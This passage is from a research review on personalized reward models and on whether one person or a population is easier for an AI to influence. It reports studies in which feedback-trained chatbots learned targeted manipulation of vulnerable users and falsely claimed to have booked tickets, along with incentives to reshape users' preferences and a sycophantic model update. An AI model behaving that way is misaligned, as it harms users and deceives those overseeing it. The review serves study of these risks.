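The study used choices from 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 people in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. On Community Alignment, the part of the model shared by all users predicted choices about three percentage points more accurately than the general-purpose reward model the study started with. Removing the parts specific to each person changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the margin of error. Restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. For users who were new to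 the model, weights learned from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons never predicted choices better than the population's weights. With only five comparisons, accuracy fell by 1.2 points because the model was fitting noise.

The method could find personal preferences when they were strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people with known tastes and found that each person's own weights predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single set of weights shared by everyone. When they planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so PRISM contains enough data per person to reveal a strong difference. Real users may still have preferences that were too weak for the method to detect or that its features couldn't express.

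Eldagla and colleagues also found an error that had inflated the accuracy of LoRe, an earlier low-dimensional model. Its published software formatted chosen replies as ordinary text but rejected replies as computer lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen reply by the brackets. When they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. LoRe also memorized its training data, matching 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones.

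Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, also found that personal models did worse than a pooled model on PRISM. On the full test set of new users, the pooled model was right 64.5% of the time, while seven personal models were right between 49% and 63% of the time. But on Reddit summaries, where Rezk and colleagues describe people's preferences as simple matters of style, the best personal model reached 87% and the pooled one 74%. Dong and colleagues had found almost no difference on data from the same source, using the five busiest annotators and a much larger model. Rezk and colleagues tested 31 other annotators with a very small model, so the size of the gain seems to depend on the setup as well as the people.

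*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result on real users. Its model uses a person's past choices to write a description of them and a set of weighted criteria for the current request, then scores each reply against those criteria. It writes new criteria for each request, so it can allow for a user who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones at home. Zhang and colleagues tested it on people's choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI replies.

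| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one set of criteria | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, average of 32 sets for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 sets for the user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 sets from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the extra gain in the later rows comes from averaging, which reduces the noise in the model's own judgments, much as averaging a person's repeated judgments does. Adding similar users helped slightly, but using them alone was worse than using the pooled model. On PRISM, the basic model beats the pooled one by only two points.

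Even these gains are hard to interpret. The benchmark includes only users and questions that earlier researchers had selected as suitable for personalization, so the average user would probably gain less. P-GenRM also reasons in writing before it gives a score, while the pooled model doesn't, so some of its advantage may come from the reasoning instead of the information about the user. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training the same kind of model to write criteria for people in general.

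### Finding the criteria and using past choices

A reward model may fail because it doesn't know what a person wants or because it can't apply that knowledge to a reply. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized RewardBench*, using questions from 2,830 people and criteria for what each person wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one answer that met the criteria and another meant to avoid them. The best of the standard models, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the intended answer at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area.

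The main test gave Gemini-3-Flash no personal information, so that figure doesn't measure how well the model used it. The model beat the 50% expected by chance because many personal criteria overlap with what people in general want. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in other respects, and people rated them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. When Ma and colleagues gave the model each person's true criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

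The difficulty was therefore finding out what the person wanted. Adding the person's past questions to the prompt made most models less accurate. Using another model to infer likely criteria from those questions recovered the lost accuracy, and often made the models more accurate than they were with no personal information, but they were still much less accurate than with the true criteria. This supports asking users directly what they want from an answer. However, real users may find it hard to say, and real replies rarely meet or miss their criteria as completely as the test replies did.

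A reward model can also pick up on the topics of a person's past choices without learning which replies the person preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested for this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in users' histories. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite tastes, so a model that had learned from it should change its predictions. When models that read the history in their prompts had predicted correctly before the swap, they made the same prediction afterward 86% of the time. They may have relied on clues such as the topics a user had asked about.

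Wang and colleagues' own method turns each past choice into a small change to the model's parameters, which links the chosen reply more strongly to a high score and the rejected reply less strongly. Reversing all the past choices exactly reverses these changes, and in the test it flipped predictions 78% of the time, up from 14%. Accuracy was 61% to 75%, depending on the dataset and model, compared with 49% to 58% for the pooled model. But the users were simulated and the models were very small, with at most about a billion parameters, so the test shows how to make a model respond to choices but not how much real people's choices would help.

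### From ranking replies to writing them

A reward model that ranks finished replies well may still be a poor guide for an assistant writing new ones. Rezk and colleagues tested a method that uses a personal reward model to adjust an assistant's output during writing. At each step, the language model generates several possible next words, and the reward model's scores influence the choice among them. A developer can therefore use one assistant for everyone instead of fine-tuning a copy for each user.

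On Reddit summaries and PRISM, a reward model's accuracy was only weakly related to how well the assistant it guided distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones. The rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 0 means that two rankings are unrelated and 1 that they are identical.

To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues asked models to write titles for researchers' papers from the abstracts, then compared these with the titles the researchers had chosen. They scored the word overlap from 0 to 100. The table shows results for a language model with seven billion parameters.

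| Method | Ranking accuracy | Overlap with the researcher's own title |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization or reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Guided by a pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A 19-point difference in ranking accuracy had no effect on the titles. For language models with at least three billion parameters, putting examples of the user's preferences in the prompt worked better than any reward model, but it slightly worsened the smallest model's results. The smallest model's result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that very small models make poor use of past choices. The results for the larger models suggest that today's much larger assistants could learn a person's style from examples, without a personal reward model. However, word overlap is a rough measure,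 and a researcher's earlier titles may help by supplying the right technical terms as well as the right style.

Using the same reward model to guide an assistant and to judge its writing can hide such failures. When Rezk and colleagues did this, the pooled model scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, even though overlap had improved only slightly. The assistant had learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly, whether or not it resembled what the researcher would write.

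Ma and colleagues are more optimistic that accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be. But they compared only six models, and the correlation between the accuracy and usefulness rankings was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 replies and 0.37 when they used it for training. The least accurate model came second in both practical tests.

Developers may not need to ask each user to compare replies, because the user's past writing may reveal much of the same information. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a model that ranked candidate texts using only a profile of the user's past content. On three datasets, it matched the best personal reward model within the margin of error, although that model had also learned from each user's labeled choices.

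### Simulating particular people

Language models can also imitate individuals when given much more information about them. The best tests compare the imitation's accuracy with how consistently the person repeats their own answers. Park and colleagues built simulations of their 1,052 participants from two-hour interviews and tested how well these predicted the participants' answers to the General Social Survey. The simulations scored about 85% on a normalized scale, where 100% means predicting someone's answers as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier do. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, this doesn't mean that 85% of the answers matched.

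Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so a normalized score of 85% implies that the simulations were right about 68% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, for a normalized score of 75%. By this rough calculation, simulations based on a two-hour interview closed a little under half of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, had a normalized score of about 70%, no better than guessing the most common answer.

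A high accuracy score on a single question can overstate how well a model predicts differences between individuals. In one of Park and colleagues' analyses with the language model GPT-4o, simulations predicted views on health spending correctly 70% of the time, or 91% normalized, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers was only 0.36. Most people gave similar answers, so a simulation could be right about most of them without identifying who would disagree. On spending for space exploration, the simulations were right only 33% of the time, or 45% normalized.

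For Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues collected more than 500 answers from each participant and used them to build "digital twins". *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic twins were 71.7% accurate on average, which is about 88% of participants' consistency with themselves. This measure again gives partial credit for near misses. Five hundred answers are far more than most users would give an assistant, although years of messages might contain as much information.

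Both studies mostly concern opinions, personality and economic choices, where people differ in lasting ways. Preferences between two competent AI replies may depend less on the person, which would help explain why personal reward models gain so little on PRISM and Community Alignment. If so, an assistant could have accurate information about a user's politics and habits and still predict their choice between two replies little better than a pooled model.

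### Accuracy for people and for groups

A model can predict how a group will answer with little information about any one member. If 60% of a group prefer blunt replies, a model that predicts 57% is only three points off. But even someone who knows the exact figure, and nothing else about the members, can guess a randomly chosen member's preference correctly only 60% of the time.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures group accuracy by the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted results to match the actual ones. Its model misplaced about 6% of answers on opinion surveys and 4.5% on new questions from surveys of a kind it had trained on. Its training data included no interviews or individual records. By contrast, Park and colleagues' simulations got roughly a third of individual answers wrong, even after two-hour interviews.

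The two error rates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much harder individuals are to predict. Much of the accuracy for groups also came from the similarity of groups within a country. Using the national result for every group misplaced 5.6% of answers, only about one percentage point more than the model did. The model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, which is a harder test of whether it had learned anything specific about them.

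Individual accuracy doesn't guarantee group accuracy either. The Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects researchers tested, such as how a change in a question shifts people's average answer. Errors that all the twins share don't cancel out in the average, so if each twin's predicted rating is half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high.

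## Whether one person or a population is easier to influence

An assistant can predict a user's answers perfectly and still serve the user badly if something has made those answers differ from what the user wants. The assistant may change the people it learns from, for example by flattering a writer until the writer expects praise. People may misreport their preferences to get their way. A few contributors may also corrupt the data that a shared model learns from. Averaging over many people can limit the damage from a few unreliable answers, but it does not correct for an assistant that pushes everybody in the same direction.

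### Why an assistant may gain by changing its users

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may work better than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with her diet and her assistant, although she might have been horrified by that outcome when she made the first request.

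Most training methods assume that a person would always score the same outcome the same way. Carroll and colleagues instead let the scores depend on the person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, the AI's actions can change that state, so the developer has to decide which state's scores to use.

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would currently score being shown them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would score it at +100. If the AI counts whatever score Bob gives at the time, showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than it earns by leaving him alone.

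An AI benefits from changing someone when the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Suppose an assistant scores 6 points per reply from a writer who wants honest criticism, and could score 8 after teaching that writer to enjoy praise. If it loses 10 points of satisfaction while making the change, it makes up the loss in five replies. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person whose preferences can change once, irreversibly. If the changed person would give higher scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing the change.

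Training the AI to consider only its next action removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait raises a reader's engagement today but erodes their trust later, so a system that ignores the future has the strongest incentive to produce it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight standards for whose evaluation should count, and find a drawback in each.

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
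|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it rewards influence even more |
| Those the person had at the start | Locks in views that the person might have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
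| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Those at the next moment only | Makes the AI less capable and leaves clickbait attractive |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Requires the developer to choose it, and can still lead the person away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

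Relying on a person's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Another character, Derek, wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

This is Pettigrew's problem of changing selves, with the added difficulty that the assistant helps determine which later self will exist. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a simple solution exists, but they point out that people help each other acceptably without one. Populations have this problem too. If an AI could convert Bob, it might also convert a thousand people like him, and their average preference would change as much as his.

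### Manipulation learned from user feedback

The number of people makes more difference if an AI can treat each of them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, a chatbot that gave therapist-style advice was encouraging drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them, and a chatbot whose ticket-booking tool always failed was falsely telling users that it had booked their tickets.

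The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to the other 98%. The chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases and backfired in others. The booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but began talking users out of making them.

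The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation but doesn't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues also explain why individuals may be easier to manipulate than a group. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so the model can learn what works on each kind of user. The researchers expect that giving each user a separate model would make the problem worse.

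The November 2026 study *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* found similar targeting when the model could see users' traits. When traits are hidden, training in theory favors the behavior with the best average rating across all users, which protects people whose weaknesses are rare but not people whose weaknesses are common. If the model can't distinguish the vulnerable 2% of users from the other 98%, harmful encouragement raises the average rating only if each vulnerable user rewards it more than 49 times as strongly as each of the others penalizes it. That can't happen if every thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts equally. But if 60% of users like undeserved reassurance and the rest dislike it equally strongly, the model learns to reassure everyone.

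Feedback from real users has led to milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "love" reactions, which users had often given to messages such as "bye, sending love!" In the most aggressive version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, explains that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbot's developers did not train directly on predicted thumbs-ups and used them only as one of several scores for ranking replies.

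Some of what users approve may also harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they would regret received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. This could mean that short-term approval is a poor measure of what people want, or that some people sincerely want to hand decisions over, and as with Alice, we can't tell which from the approval alone.

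### When numbers protect

Suppose 1,000 people rate a reply on a 100-point scale, and somebody persuades ten of them to raise their ratings by 50 points each. The average rises by

10 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.5 points

If something instead raises everyone's rating by 3 points, the average rises by 3 points, six times as much, although no single rating has changed enough to look suspicious. With a million raters, the ten would move the average by only 0.0005 points, but the shared influence would still move it by 3. Using the median instead of the average would nearly eliminate the effect of the ten but leave the shared shift unchanged.

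An assistant that served one of the ten would be wrong by 50 points. A population is therefore much safer than an individual from influences that reach only a few people. But it is no safer from influences that reach everyone, such as one AI model talking to millions of people, which act like errors that all raters share.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the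 problem worse in some cases.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A handful of expert testers, who were judging something other than whether they liked it, felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. Testing the update on more users would not have helped, because it would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

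Users' approval can push a model in one direction even when they disagree about many things, because people with opposite opinions can all like being agreed with. If one user thinks a vaccine is dangerous and another thinks it is harmless, each may reward the model for agreeing. Averaging their feedback cancels out their opinions about the vaccine but still rewards the model for agreeing with users.

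In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training magnifies this bias. As described earlier, idealized training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × score). For a given prompt, training makes the model agree with a user's false belief more often exactly when this factor is higher on average for replies that agree than for replies that correct the user. Suppose a model originally agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.5 higher than every correction. Training will raise the rate of agreement to 41% with β at 1, and to 76% with β at 4. If the model almost never agreed to begin with, moderate training would change little.

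Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing replies to stop sycophancy from rising, which is 0.5 in this example. This works for a population or an individual because it corrects the bias directly rather than relying on more answers to dilute it. But the developer needs a reliable way to tell when a user's belief is false and when a reply agrees with it. This is harder when the belief is a writer's opinion of their own story than when it is a mistake in arithmetic.

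### How far AI can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the most advanced models of the time moved people about 9 to 12 points further toward the model's assigned position. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

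Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether tailoring arguments to each participant made them more persuasive. Every tailoring method gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some added nine facts such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. Asking models to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

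Gârbacea acknowledges that a personal model could learn a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities and use them to manipulate that user. The small effect of tailoring suggests that this risk matters less than it might seem for political arguments, since most people respond to much the same material. The effect could still be larger when an assistant can draw on years of conversations or gives advice about money or relationships. Tailoring matters most when only a few people are vulnerable, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

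AI can also change people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favored one side, and both their text and their opinions shifted toward that side.

A larger study from the same research group, published in March 2026, gave similar results. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing while software suggested phrases in favor of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote unaided. Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions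 shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so writing alongside the AI seems to matter. The study measured only short-term effects.

These experiments all showed people biased or persuasive text, which they may seldom see in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to come up naturally in conversation. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

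Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Low exposure explains part of the gap. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even users who did receive the hidden arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark is apparently much weaker than a sustained argument.

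Dividing each shift by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Influence | Average shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| One persuasive conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | About 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale | 9–12% |
| One essay written with a biased assistant (described by Dolan) | Nearly 0.5 on a five-point scale | About 12% |
| One persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.49 on a five-point scale | 12% |
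| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 0.05 on a five-point scale | 1% |

The averages don't show how much the effect varied between people. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The population's average is the same either way, but an assistant that serves one person would have a slightly wrong target in the first case, and either a very wrong target or an undistorted one in the second.

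Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents would partly cancel out in a national average. A company that wanted to change policy would push everyone in the same direction, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election. Mor Naaman, who co-wrote the writing-assistant study, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough. Hidden persuasion with an effect this small would barely change an assistant's model of any one user, but it could change a collective decision.

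### Misreporting to get one's way

People can also distort a target by lying about their preferences. Suppose Maya and Leo share an assistant that uses Borda count to choose between a blunt, a mixed and a gentle reply. Pooled reward models follow this rule in the ideal case. Each person gives two points to their favorite, one to the next and none to the last, and ties go to the blunt reply. Maya prefers blunt, then mixed, then gentle. Leo prefers mixed, then blunt, then gentle.

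| What they report | Blunt | Mixed | Gentle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 3 | 3 | 0 | Blunt |
| Leo moves blunt to last place | 2 | 3 | 1 | Mixed |
| Each moves the other's favorite to last place | 2 | 2 | 2 | Blunt, on the tie-break |

Leo gets his favorite by pretending to like the blunt reply least. If Maya likewise pretends to like the mixed reply least, the gentle reply ties with the others, even though both of them actually like it least.

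Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't generally stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every possible combination of rankings and allows at least three different options to win. Under such a rule, either one person always gets their favorite among the options that can win, or in some situation somebody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

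An assistant that gives its only user whatever they rank first is the harmless version of that exception. The user can't gain by lying, because an honest answer already gets them their favorite. This advantage of aligning to one person depends on the assistant relying on that user alone. Suppose it instead combines 43% of the user's rating with 57% of the crowd's average, as the best blend did in an earlier example. If the crowd's average for bluntness is 4 and the user wants 5, an honest answer produces only 4.43. To get 5, the user has to report about 6.3. Using other people's ratings helps a new user whose answers are noisy, but it gives a user who knows exactly what they want a reason to exaggerate. People may also hide embarrassing habits, or claim expertise to get past an assistant's refusals.

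The theorem doesn't show that misreporting is common or easy. In a large population, one person rarely changes the result. For example, if one of 1,000 raters shifts their rating by 50 points, the average changes by 0.05 points. Successful misreporting also often requires knowing how others will answer. Organized groups have more to gain from misreporting than individuals do.

The problem also disappears if users' preferences are single-peaked and the assistant uses the median of their reported ideals. Suppose three users' ideal levels of bluntness are 2, 5 and 9 out of 10. If the assistant uses the average, 5.3, the third user can raise it to 5.7 by reporting 10. If it uses the median, 5, that user can't move it closer to 9.

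Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose using charges to discourage dishonest ratings. Instead of picking one reply, each rater divides 100% among the replies according to how much they like them. The system combines these opinions and charges raters an amount that depends on what they report. In the model, raters want the combined opinion to be close to their own but also want to avoid the charge. Park and colleagues set the charges so that honesty is each rater's best policy whatever the others do, and the combined result maximizes a measure of everyone's welfare.

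The principle comes from auctions. Suppose one user would gain 3 units from a blunt reply, while two others would each gain 2 from a gentle one. The gentle reply should win by 4 units to 3. If the first user claims a gain of 5, the blunt reply wins, but the system charges that user the 4 units that the other two lose. Because the charge exceeds the user's real gain of 3, the user has no reason to exaggerate.

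This method is hard to apply to ordinary feedback. Users who click a thumbs-up for free may stop if it costs them anything, and a charge in money would matter less to rich users than to poor ones. The method also assumes that the system can measure the cost on the same scale as people's satisfaction with the result, which again raises the problem of comparing strength of preference between people. The method is more practical for paid raters, whose pay could depend on their reports.

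Deliberately corrupted feedback is a separate threat from exaggerated preferences. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) warns that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can affect what a shared model tells everyone, and that larger models and datasets don't necessarily make such attacks harder.

### Noticing and repairing the damage

One person can notice that an assistant has started to flatter them, tell it to stop and see the result in the next reply. A population can't react as quickly, because each user sees only a tiny part of what the model does. But people often fail to notice influence. Wu's participants rarely noticed when someone had switched their choice. Roughly three-quarters of the people who wrote with an AI in the 2026 study called its biased suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning them about the bias beforehand, or telling them afterward, didn't reduce its effect.

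More pointed warnings may work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a misconception they held. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the opposing party, and the study found that perceiving such bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. Such a warning protects people only if it is accurate. ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, so participants who resisted it may have kept a mistaken belief.

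In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users with the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The differences were only about 0.12 standard deviations, too small to show that any particular user had detected the persuasion. The researchers could see them only by comparing large groups.

Influence is easier to detect in a population mainly because people can be split into comparison groups. The smallest shift Velez and colleagues could detect with 2,566 people was 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting a shift that small in one person would be impractical. If occasion noise accounts for 34% of the variance in answers, as in the earlier illustration, its standard deviation is 0.58, about 17 times the size of the shift. The person would have to answer independently about 2,350 times before the persuasion and 2,350 times after it for the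 shift to be twice its standard error. Even then, the answers alone wouldn't show whether the AI had caused the change.

Public opinion also tends to change slowly, as Page and Shapiro found, so a sudden jump after a model update would stand out. By contrast, one person can move by ten points in a conversation for good reasons. But comparison groups work only while some people remain unexposed. If almost everyone uses the same few models, gradual influence may look like an ordinary change in public opinion. Velez and colleagues suggest having outsiders regularly send chatbots the same questions to check whether the answers become more political. Such audits don't need an unexposed population, but they could miss a model that treats only certain users differently.

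A developer can repair a shared model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did within days of its update, whereas a developer with a separate model for each user might have to find and correct thousands of different distortions. Withdrawing a model doesn't reverse its effects on people, though. Some of the shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' participants was still there a month later. A developer aligning a model to a population can go back to answers collected before the influence began, or ask people who were never exposed to it. With only one user, the developer can show them their earlier answers and ask which they still agree with, but the reply may reflect the assistant's influence.
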